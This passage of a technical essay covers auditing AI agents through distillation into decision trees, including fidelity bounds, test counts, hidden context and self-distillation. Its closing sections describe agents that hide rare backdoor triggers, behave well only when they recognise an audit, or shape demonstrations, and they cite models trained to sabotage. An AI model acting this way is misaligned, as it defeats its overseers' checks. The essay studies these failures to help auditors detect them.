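In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) went a step further than Bastani and colleagues and checked whether what they found in the students also held for the teachers. The teachers were neural networks that steered five simulated drones around a 20-by-20 grid for up to 200 steps. The drones exchanged short coded messages and tried to capture three targets.

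Farooq and Iqbal trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 recorded decisions. Given the same raw observations as the networks, the trees matched only 78.2% of the networks' decisions. They then designed 50 inputs by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range, which raised the match to 97.9%. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. For human readers, they suggest extracting the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

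PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process, then checked 18 properties. Five concerned safety, six progress on the task and seven cooperation. The trees met 16, including all five on safety, but they did not capture all three targets often enough or divide roles clearly enough.

These calculations describe a model of the trees. At the end of each branch, the model takes the tree's action most of the time and a random one otherwise, to allow for the tree's errors. A model of all five drones would have been too large, so PRISM examined them two at a time, with the others replaced by statistical patterns from 1,000 recorded runs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for the ten pairs, which came to 0.3%. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim this is a guaranteed maximum. They estimate that allowing for uncertainty in the recorded patterns would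 raise it to about 0.8%, still under their limit of 1%.

To find out whether the results applied to the teachers, they simulated 10,000 runs with the original networks in control.

| Property | Requirement | Model of the trees | Original networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
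| Team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did slightly better than the model in every row, and each verdict stayed the same. The comparison covers six of the 18 properties. It leaves out two of the five safety properties, the ones about deadlock and staying in contact.

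This is good evidence about the networks, but nearly all of it comes from the simulation. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 runs means about 20 collisions, enough to conclude that the true rate is well below 1%. The same runs would have supported that conclusion without the trees. The trees did help explain the result, since 68% of the disagreements occurred where drones were crowded together and only 7% where two were close to colliding.

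Farooq and Iqbal also point out that their results assume drones that start at random positions. PRISM can recalculate the results for drones that start in a cluster without any new training, but this would only show how the trees behave. The 97.9% fidelity figure was measured from random starts, so checking how the networks behave from a cluster would require new simulations.

### What fidelity alone can carry over

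Fidelity limits how much two models' risks can differ. Suppose the student and the teacher each carry out the same run, with the same random draws.

1. Both runs are identical until the first step at which the two models choose different actions.
2. If something bad happens in one run and not in the other, the models must have disagreed at some earlier step.
3. The difference between their probabilities of the bad event is therefore at most the probability that a run contains any disagreement.
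4. That probability is at most the expected number of disagreements per run. If the models disagree on a share ε of steps, the expected number is Hε, where H is the horizon.

So, for any bad event,

|P(teacher) − P(student)| ≤ Hε

The share ε must be measured on complete runs by one of the two models. For the drones, ε is 2.1% and H is 200, so the bound is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. Even 4.2 is too low, because it counts only one drone's decisions. Five drones make up to 1,000 decisions in a run, so we should expect about 21 disagreements.

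To infer from the trees' 0.3% collision risk that the networks' risk is under 1%, auditors would need Hε to be below 0.7%. Even for a single drone, that means fidelity above 99.996%. Similarly, if auditors prove that a payments tree with 99.9% fidelity never breaks a rule, they can conclude only that the agent breaks it in at most 20% of tasks.

The auditors can tighten the bound by stopping at the third step and counting the share of runs that contain any disagreement. This helps if disagreements cluster in a few runs. If they occur independently at 2.1% per step, nearly 99% of runs contain at least one.

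The bound matters in practice. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote small neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger when fuel was low. One network chose the best action in only 37.9% of situations but met this requirement with certainty. After corrections, it chose the best action in 98.4% of situations and never met the requirement. These percentages weight every possible situation equally, including ones the taxi never reaches, which is another reason to measure fidelity on actual runs. Still, the result shows that a few wrong actions in critical situations can determine whether a policy meets its requirement.

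Gross discovered the failure without any student. A program called COOL-MC queried the network in every situation the taxi could reach, and a second program then calculated the exact probability of meeting the requirement. Where this is possible, it is better than distillation because the result applies to the network itself. The method requires a complete model of the task and a manageable number of situations, at most 16,496 in these experiments. The result also covers only what the model covers. For example, of six networks that completed two jobs with certainty, two never completed a third.

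### How many tests the teacher needs

When the student's fidelity to the teacher isn't enough to extend a proof about the student to the teacher, the auditors have to test the teacher itself. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for p, which gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

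To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the auditors therefore need about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 47,000. A few dozen clean runs can rule out only much higher failure rates. Bastani and colleagues' network for toy Pong played 50 perfect games, which is compatible with losing one game in 17. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of testing for similar control policies, calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% at 90% confidence.

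Safety tests of language models are often too small to catch rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that a model with no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still answer one in every 174 harmfully. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set in that review, the rate could still be one in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in the 520-prompt test.

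Measuring fidelity doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. To use the bound to establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 tasks, the payments auditors would have to show that the tree and the agent disagree on fewer than one request in two million. By the rule of three, that takes six million requests with no disagreements, or 30,000 tasks of 200 requests each. They could instead watch the agent directly in those 30,000 tasks, without building the tree.

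The runs have to be independent and resemble the work the agent will actually do. Replaying one day's requests 30,000 times would mostly show auditors how the agent handles that day's requests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that AI developers report some results from repeated attempts at a single task and others from sets of tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Readers can't treat those attempts as independent trials, and a reported rate of 0% means little without the number of tests behind it. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it reacts to rare triggers.

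#### Testing where the rule applies

Auditors can run far fewer tests if they test only where a failure is possible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) develops this idea for ordinary software. Sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion. If a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region that contains a share w of all cases, the overall failure rate is w times the rate inside that region, so only the region needs testing.

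Nobody has a proof about the payments agent, but some rules themselves limit the region where a breach can occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a large payment to a supplier with new bank details. The agent can break the rule about such payments only on those requests. If the auditors collect 3,000 independent, realistic examples and the agent holds every payment, its breach rate is below 0.1% within that group and below one in a million across all requests. Establishing the same overall limit by sampling randomly from all requests would have taken three million of them.

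If the tree puts every payment of this kind on hold, any breach by the agent is also a disagreement with the tree. The auditors can therefore look where the two are likely to differ, perhaps at amounts just above the limit or in branches with few training examples. This works less well for failures that build up over many steps. A drone that turns the wrong way in open space may cause a collision much later, so the auditors can't test only near misses.

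### Comparing the student with real outcomes

A claim about averages needs much less support than a claim that something never happens. If the tree and the agent disagree on a share ε of all requests, and a group of suppliers sends a share g of all requests, the two disagree on at most ε/g of that group's requests. With 98% fidelity, if a group sends 20% of requests, the agent's rate of holding that group's payments is within ten percentage points of the tree's. If the group sends only 1% of requests, the limit is 200%, which is too high to be useful.

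Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare to look for average patterns of this kind in risk-scoring models that companies and public bodies keep secret. Auditors don't have to query the teacher. They need only past cases with the scores, the outcomes, and at least some of the information that went into the scores.

"Distill-and-Compare" trains two readable models on the same cases and inputs. The student predicts the teacher's score, and the outcome model predicts what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The student alone can show that the score rises with age, but not whether risk does. Where the two models differ, the teacher may be treating a group as more or less risky than its actual outcomes justify.

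Both models have to take a form that allows a direct comparison. Tan and colleagues use additive models:

prediction = h₀ + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each input x_i has its own curve h_i, and some pairs of inputs have a joint term. An auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and plot the difference. There is no similarly obvious way to compare two decision trees. Some scores need rescaling before the comparison. With the Chicago police score, for example, risk barely changed below 350 points and rose sharply above that. The method also puts a margin of error around each difference so that auditors don't mistake noise for bias.

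#### Four scores

Tan and colleagues began with two scores they already knew something about: the weapons score whose formula their student recovered exactly, and the Chicago police score, which estimates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The published Chicago data contain 16 inputs, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The student received all 16 but gave weight only to those eight. The unused inputs include race and sex, and some of them were informative in the outcome model.

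A flat curve for race means only that race adds nothing once the other inputs are known. The score can still be higher on average for one race if it depends on inputs that are correlated with race. Tan and colleagues stress that removing race from a model's inputs doesn't prevent bias and makes it harder to detect.

For COMPAS, the score for the risk of a further arrest, the two models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences. They differed on several other points:

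- The student gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes supported.
- It gave women a higher risk than the outcomes supported, and men a lower one.
- It gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model put young people's risk highest.
- The models also diverged for people over 70.

Some of these groups are small. Women make up 19% of the cases, people aged 18 to 20 only 3%, and people over 70 only 0.5%. The outcomes may also be biased by past discrimination against African Americans. Tan and colleagues list several possible explanations for a difference, including scarce data and a teacher simpler than the outcome model, and say that only further tests could decide between them.

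The fourth score, from the online lender Lending Club, covered loans made from 2007 to 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. This effect was much weaker in the student. The lender may have been slow to adjust its score as conditions changed.

The payments company could use the same method. It would train one additive model on the agent's decisions and another on which payments proved fraudulent, then look for kinds of supplier that the agent trusts more than their fraud record justifies. The auditors wouldn't have to guess in advance where the problem was. Tan and colleagues see this as a main advantage over audits that test one or two chosen characteristics.

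#### Checking for missing inputs

The comparison can mislead if the teacher used information that the auditors don't have. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the two models' errors are positively correlated, as they will be if a missing input affects the score and also helps to predict the outcome, because both models will then tend to go wrong on the same cases.

They found no meaningful correlation for the weapons, Chicago and Lending Club scores, but a small, clear one for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13. The COMPAS data may well have been incomplete, because they came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had obtained them through a public records request. A shortage of cases was less likely to explain the student's poor fidelity, because adding 3,000 people reduced its typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98 points on the ten-point scale, and cutting the training data to 1,000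 people raised it only to 2.1.

The test can miss the problems auditors most need to catch. Suppose the payments agent holds invoices because of a layout detail that has nothing to do with fraud. The student makes errors because it can't see the layout, but the outcome model does no worse without it. Their errors are therefore unrelated, and the test doesn't detect that anything is missing. The auditors would notice only that the student fits poorly and that more flexible students fit no better.

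## When the teacher uses information the student cannot see

Suppose the payments agent can look up a "vetted supplier" flag in the purchasing department's system, but the auditors' logs omit this flag. The company wants large payments to suppliers with new bank details to be held. The agent holds them unless the flag is set, which is the case for 2% of these payments. The agent is following a fixed rule and concealing nothing, but the auditors' data lack one of the rule's inputs.

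A decision tree that gives only the most likely action will hold all of these payments. The auditors can prove that the tree never approves one, but the tree doesn't contain the agent's exception. A student that gives probabilities will assign "approve" a 2% chance on every such payment. The auditors would then conclude that the agent occasionally approves one by mistake, at random, and is equally likely to do so with any supplier. But if a fraudster who controls a flagged supplier sent ten of these payments, the agent would approve all ten. The chance that the student would approve all ten is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

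The missing flag does little harm if the company lets the tree decide, because a few payments to vetted suppliers wait for human review. But if the company keeps using the agent, the audit has missed the weakness it was meant to find. For a language-model agent, such hidden context could also be an operator instruction, a stored memory or a database search result.

### Why a perfect copy can still fail

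*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a student learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. In a simplified version, the driver has two possible actions, and the tail light determines which is right. The driver always chooses correctly and receives a reward of 1. In the footage, each action appears half the time in every traffic situation, so a student that reproduces these frequencies exactly is right half the time and averages 0.5. More footage would not help, and no other rule based on the same footage could do better.

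The tail light is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and its result. Zhang and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can match the teacher's reward if the student sees everything that directly affects the teacher's action and no hidden factor influences both that action and something else. They also proved a more general condition for an overseer who knows only which quantities influence which. In that case, the student is guaranteed to match the teacher's reward if and only if some set of its inputs accounts for every link between action and reward other than the action's own effect. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended this condition to tasks with many decisions.

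Whether the student can match the payments agent's reward depends on what the flag means. If staff set it after phoning the supplier, it is evidence that a payment is genuine, and a student that approves 2% of payments at random will earn less reward than the agent. If the flag has nothing to do with fraud, random approvals will earn just as much on average. But these theorems concern only reward, and auditors who rely on the student to learn what the agent does would be misled in both cases.

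#### Inputs that mislead the student

Giving the student more inputs can also make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a student trained to drive from recordings of a driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the student learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking well in the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the student brakes, so the student doesn't brake for pedestrians. A student trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

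In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, a student given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The payments logs could cause a similar problem. If a field records when the bank released the money, a tree that checks whether the field is empty will agree with the agent almost perfectly on those logs. But the field is always empty when the decision has to be made, so the tree would be useless as a replacement for the agent.

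The remedy is to change one input and see whether the teacher's action changes. In the driving example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and watch whether the driver brakes. To choose informative cases, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, find situations in which different subsets lead to different actions, and query the teacher about those. This took far fewer queries than DAgger. When nobody can query the teacher, they run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid queries and rewards by varying the state in which a task begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that affects the teacher.

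### A student that copies its own guess

A student with a memory might work out the hidden context from what has happened so far. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong with a five-armed bandit, a row of five slot machines called arms. One arm, θ, is the best, and each arm is equally likely to be θ. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the other arms 10% of the time. The student sees which arms were pulled and what they paid, but not which arm is best.

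When the student watches the teacher, each choice of arm is a clue to θ. Let a_i be the arm pulled in round i and o_i the result. The probability of each θ, given the history, is then proportional to

P(θ) × Π_i [ P(a_i | θ) × P(o_i | θ, a_i) ]

When the student itself chooses the arms, its choices reveal nothing about θ, because it doesn't know θ. Only the results count, so the correct probability is proportional to

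P(θ) × Π_i P(o_i | θ, a_i)

The term that differs is P(a_i | θ), the probability that the teacher would pull arm a_i if θ were the best arm. A student trained on recordings learns to include this term because the teacher made every choice in them, and it keeps including the term when it makes the choices itself.

Suppose the student's first pull is arm 3, chosen at random, and it pays nothing. The correct probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 20% to 7.7%, but the student trained on recordings raises it to 33%. This student treats its own choice as evidence that arm 3 is six times as likely to be the best as each of the other arms, since 60% is six times 10%. The failure reduces that ratio only by a factor of three, so the student still considers arm 3 twice as likely to be the best as each of the others.

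Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with the arms relabelled so that arm 1 is the best. With the mistaken formula, one student found arm 1, another pulled arm 3 on 19 of its 20 turns, and the third mostly pulled arm 2. With the correct formula, all three students tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of task for 2,000 rounds while varying how often the teacher erred and how often the feedback was wrong. With some settings, the student trained on recordings did as well as the teacher. With others, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it succeeded in only one run in five. A small change in the settings could turn success into failure. A more error-prone teacher made the student's task easier, because a student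 infers less from the choices of a teacher that often errs. The student that used the correct formula matched the teacher at every setting except the one where the feedback carried no information.

A payments student with a memory could make the same mistake. In the logs, if the agent approves one large payment to a supplier with new bank details, that supplier is flagged, and the agent approves all later payments of that kind to it. When the student is in charge, it approves 2% of first payments at random, treats its own approval as a sign of the flag, and approves every later payment to that supplier. Auditors would correctly learn from its runs that the agent exempts whole suppliers. But if the student replaced the agent, it would exempt suppliers that nobody had vetted.

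### When querying repairs the problem

Query-based correction removes the misleading term. The teacher knows the hidden context when it answers, while the history contains the student's own actions. Over many runs, those actions are unrelated to the teacher's answers, so the student learns to ignore them and rely on their results. Ortega and colleagues point out that if nothing were hidden, a student able to predict the teacher perfectly would gain little from DAgger. When context is hidden, training on recordings leaves a bias that neither a more powerful student nor more data can remove.

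Swamy and colleagues proved that querying works under two main conditions:

- The context must be identifiable, meaning that the history eventually reveals enough about it to predict what the teacher would do.
- Mistakes must be recoverable, meaning that the teacher could make up for any early error at a limited cost.

The student's average loss per step then approaches a value no higher than its long-run error rate multiplied by the loss added by recovering from one mistake. Errors made while it is still inferring the context don't affect this long-run average. For a student trained on recordings, the corresponding bound adds up all the errors, including the early ones, and in some tasks the loss is that large.

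Another experiment used a simulated running robot. The teacher knew the target speed, while the student saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slow. Giving the student a memory of the last five steps made behaviour cloning worse. With DAgger, the same memory caused no sharp drop in reward and eventually helped the student predict the teacher's actions.

The payments task may fail both conditions. If nothing in a supplier's record depends on the flag, the student cannot infer the flag from any amount of history. And if the student sends money to a fraudster while it is still learning, the company may never get it back. The agent must also be able to see the flag when it answers queries. If the auditors build their simulated requests from logs without the flag, the agent will probably treat every supplier as unflagged, and its answers will not show the exception.

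An auditor with only recordings has fewer options. Ortega and colleagues regard this as an open problem. More data would not solve it, because once the student departs from a recording, the rest no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the student's action may come from a different context. Some methods make progress by adding assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses earlier parts of the trajectory to separate real causes from hidden noise. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports that earlier causal methods perform poorly on long tasks with many inputs, and proposes two new algorithms for such tasks.

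### When copying a better-informed teacher pays off

Robotics researchers often deliberately give the teacher information the student cannot see. In a simulator, a teacher that can read the robot's exact state is much easier to train than one that works from camera images. The researchers then distil this teacher into a student that sees only the images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines when this works better than training the student directly by reinforcement learning.

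They measure what is hidden by the decodability error. Let b_h(s) be the probability that an ideal observer would give to hidden state s at step h, after seeing everything the student has seen. The error at that step is

ε_h = E[ 1 − max_s b_h(s) ]

ε_h is zero if the history always reveals the state. They proved a bound for a student that has ideal beliefs about the state and acts as the teacher would in a state drawn from those beliefs. The probability of any event under this student differs from its probability under the teacher by at most 2 × Σ_h ε_h. If 2% of requests come from flagged suppliers and nothing reveals the flag, ε_h is 0.02 at each of the payments task's 200 steps. The bound is then 8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

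A refined version of the bound counts only uncertainty about the teacher's action. If, as before, one request in 1,000 is a large payment to a supplier with new bank details, and the flag matters only for those requests, the average error is 0.00002 and the bound is 0.8%. This would reassure a company that wants a replacement for the agent, but it should not reassure an auditor of the agent, because the entire 0.8% comes from the payments that the safety rule covers.

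#### Predictable and unpredictable worlds

Song and colleagues considered tasks in which each observation identifies the hidden state except with a small probability δ. If the world changes predictably, old observations remain useful and the decodability error soon becomes tiny. The reward of a student that remembers everything can then fall short of the teacher's by only an amount proportional to δ, however long the task. If the world changes at random, old observations go out of date, and in some such tasks even the best student's behaviour differs from the teacher's by an amount that grows with δH, up to the maximum possible. Reinforcement learning can do better in these tasks because it looks for the best actions given what the student can see, whether or not the teacher would take them.

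Their experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Without added noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and humanoid. When they added random noise to the movements of the dog and humanoid, reinforcement learning gained an advantage that generally grew with the noise. A longer memory didn't help the distilled students, but it sometimes helped those trained by reinforcement learning.

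Behaviour cloning also lost more reward per step as the tasks got longer, which Foster and colleagues did not find on similar tasks where the student could see everything. Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because the student cannot match the teacher, not because it has too little data. Hidden context may therefore bring back the compounding errors that a student with full information can avoid.

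#### Actions the teacher never needs

Distillation can also fail because a well-informed teacher never has to look for information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates this with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 1, and listening for the tiger first reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher knows where the tiger is and never listens. Its student therefore learns to open a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, although it could earn 0.9 by listening first. Similarly, a payments agent that can see the flag does not need to phone a supplier, so its student would never learn to phone.

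One remedy is to change the teacher. Li and colleagues train the teacher and student together and restrict the teacher whenever the student can't imitate it. Song and colleagues found that a teacher trained with more noise than the student would face could be better to copy. These changes help only a developer who wants a good replacement for the teacher.

### Language models that have seen the answer

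On-policy self-distillation, a recent variant of on-policy distillation for training language models to reason, is a clear test of hidden context. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes a worked solution to the maths problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than 200 works on the method.

Three papers from 2026 prove that the student can at best learn the average of what the teacher would do across all the hidden contexts that fit what the student sees. They are *Self-Distilled RLVR* by Yang, Qin and colleagues, *PAST* by Feng, Feng and Chen, and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* by Hossain, Kousar and Tourni. Let z be what the student sees, R the hidden context, A the teacher's action, q_R the teacher's probabilities in context R, q̄ their average over contexts, and p the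 student's probabilities. The average forward KL loss splits into two parts:

E_R[ KL(q_R ‖ p) ] = I(A; R | z) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Training can reduce the last term to zero by making p equal to q̄. The other term, the mutual information, measures how much the teacher's action depends on the hidden context, and training the student cannot change it. For the large payments to suppliers with new bank details, q̄ gives "approve" a probability of 2%, and the loss cannot fall below about 0.098.

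A highly capable teacher may therefore teach the student nothing. Feng and colleagues construct tasks in which the teacher always succeeds, but its advice, averaged across contexts, exactly matches what the student already does. For an answer of T tokens, the student's chance of success stays at 2^(1−T), which is 1 in 512 for ten tokens.

Yang and colleagues observed the predicted floor. When a larger teacher was given the same input as the student, the KL loss fell steadily throughout training. When the teacher was also given the solution, the loss dipped for a few steps and then stayed near its starting value. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The student also began to refer to a "reference solution" it had never been given, and did so more often as training went on. In one answer, it questioned its own calculation because the result didn't match the imaginary solution.

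The formula alone doesn't explain this decline, since a student that settled at the average would stop changing. Yang and colleagues argue that each training example pulls the student towards the teacher's behaviour in one context. These pulls cancel out on average, but training processes only a few examples at a time, so they can accumulate and teach the student to guess at the hidden solution. A student that mentions a document it doesn't have probably learned from a teacher that had one, which makes such mentions useful to auditors.

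Hidden context may matter only in some situations. Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's attempts partway and had it continue with or without seeing the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. An auditor who tested only the successful attempts might conclude that the extra information hardly mattered.

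A student can also learn to sound more confident than it should. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) links the loss of reasoning ability to teachers that express little uncertainty because they have seen the solution. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) found that training a student to be more like such a teacher shortened its answers and made it explore less, with no gain in accuracy. An auditor who used the student's confidence to judge the teacher's reasoning would miss that the teacher was confident because it had the answer.

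### How auditors can find hidden context

The main warning sign is persistent disagreement between the student and the teacher. The auditors can train students on increasing amounts of data, then train a more flexible student, such as a large neural network, that needn't be readable. If neither step reduces the disagreement, the teacher is probably either acting at random or using information the student can't see. The table shows how to distinguish the possible causes.

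| Cause of the disagreement | More recordings | More flexible student | Same request repeated to the teacher | Missing input added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Falls | Little change | Same answer | Little change |
| Student too simple | Little change | Falls | Same answer | Little change |
| Teacher acts at random | No change | No change | Answers vary | No change |
| Hidden context | No change | No change | Same answer while the context stays the same | Falls |

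Repeating a request is a simple way to tell random errors from following the flag, if the agent has the flag available each time and doesn't remember its earlier answers. An agent that errs at random 2% of the time would approve the same payment about twice in 100 attempts, while one that follows the flag would approve it every time or never. This is even easier with access to the agent's probabilities, because a random agent would give "approve" a probability of about 2% on each such payment, while one that follows the flag would give nearly 0% on most and nearly 100% on a few.

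The auditors can also look for patterns in existing logs. Among 3,000 large payments to suppliers with new bank details, the agent would approve about 60. Random slips would be scattered across suppliers, whereas an agent following a flag would approve every such payment to the flagged suppliers. Even five approvals out of five for one supplier would be strong evidence of a flag, since the chance of that with random slips is about 1 in 300 million.

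To identify the missing input, the auditors need the developer to list everything the agent can read, including its instructions, stored memories and searchable databases. They can add these inputs to the student one at a time and check whether the student and agent disagree less on fresh examples. Adding the supplier flag would remove nearly all the disagreement. This test can reveal inputs that have nothing to do with fraud, which the missing-input check in Distill-and-Compare can overlook. But a field that only records the result of a decision would also reduce the disagreement, as the brake light did. The auditors should therefore change only the suspected input and see whether the agent's decision changes.

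The same approach works when the hidden context is a document. Hossain and colleagues replaced the teacher's worked solution with the bare answer, an unrelated solution or a blank. On the failed attempts, the bare answer raised the success rate from 37% to 61%, while the unrelated solution and the blank did not improve it. This showed that the benefit came from the solution's content and not just from a longer prompt.

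Repeating past actions is a weaker sign that the teacher had hidden context, because an agent might repeat itself even if the teacher had none. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small language models often repeat a command they have just seen fail, and attributed this to a general tendency to copy text from earlier in the conversation.

Tests that query the agent can fail if it recognises that it is being studied. If the student and the agent still disagree and the auditors can't find out why, the company can restrict the agent to inputs that the auditors can record. The auditors would then need new recordings and a new student, because the old ones were based on an agent that could also see inputs the auditors hadn't recorded.

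## When the teacher behaves differently while being copied

An agent can act one way while auditors collect their data and another way afterwards. This differs from a payments agent that reads an unrecorded flag, which follows the same rule whether or not anyone is copying it. An agent can change its behavior without intending to deceive anyone, because a habit picked up in training or tampering by an outsider could have the same effect. The table separates three forms of concealment.

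| What the agent does | Assumption that fails | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger: it approves any payment whose invoice contains a certain phrase, and otherwise works normally | The data cover every kind of situation that matters | The normal behaviour, usually without the exception |
| Test recognition: it answers carefully when it recognises an auditor's query | The agent answers a query with what it would do if it were in charge | The behaviour under test |
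| Shaped demonstrations: it chooses its recorded actions for their effect on the student | The recordings are samples of the policy the agent follows in use | Whatever the agent's choices teach |

These failures are consistent with the theorems about imitation. The theorems limit the student's average loss, which hardly changes when a trigger affects only a tiny share of runs. If the teacher recognizes tests or shapes its demonstrations, the theorems still hold, but the student can be a nearly perfect copy only of how the teacher acts while the auditors are copying it.

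### How a rare trigger escapes

Suppose the phrase appears in one payment in 100,000. The chance that 50,000 independent requests contain no example is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%. By the rule of three, the auditors need about 300,000 requests, or 1,500 tasks, for a 95% chance of at least one example.

The tree may not learn from an example even if the auditors collect it. Programs that grow decision trees often require a minimum number of examples at the end of each branch. If the minimum is five, a sample of 300,000 requests has an 18% chance of containing enough, and the auditors would need about 915,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, pruning by use would probably remove a branch used so rarely. The auditors could instead read the requests on which the tree and the agent disagree, but at 98% fidelity the sample would contain about 6,000 of these, and the trigger would account for about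 three.

How often a trigger has appeared in the past is also a poor guide to the harm it can do, because a fraudster who learns the phrase can put it in every invoice.

A trigger may be the context in which a model is used instead of a phrase. In a 2026 test of its own audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code. The models carried out sabotage when Anthropic's staff used them but generally not when anyone else did. An auditor who trained a copy of such a model on its responses to outside users could collect millions of examples and see little or no sabotage.

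Query-based correction helps only if the student's own runs reach the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase in an incoming invoice, the tree encounters it no more often than the agent does, and never if the auditors write the simulated invoices themselves. The method works better when the trigger depends on the state of the task. For example, if the agent misbehaves only when the day's budget is nearly gone, a tree that overspends will often reach that state, and the agent's answers there will reveal the misbehavior.

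### The backdoor defence game

Security researchers call a hidden trigger a backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked out when a defender can catch one. They treated the problem as a game. Let F be a class of yes-or-no rules, such as all payments trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs, D, and a clean rule f from F.
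2. Chance picks a trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored rule f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the rule in full and draw more inputs from D, then has to say which of the two it received.

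The defender judges one input at a time, as a company could while its agent is working. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model without a suspect input.

The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose each rule in F approves exactly one possible payment and holds all others. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could pick the clean rule that approves x* and a backdoored rule that approves some other random payment. Whether the defender received the clean rule or the backdoored one, it would see a rule that approves one random payment, along with an unrelated random input, so it could do no better than guess which rule it had.

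#### Catching the trigger by distillation

With unlimited computation, whether the defender can win depends on the class's VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in F can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise.

The defender's winning strategy is a form of distillation. To check an input, the defender collects the suspect rule's answers on a small random sample of other inputs and uses them to predict its answer on this one. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the rule's actual answer. The samples are small enough that most of them contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the predictions reflect the clean rule.

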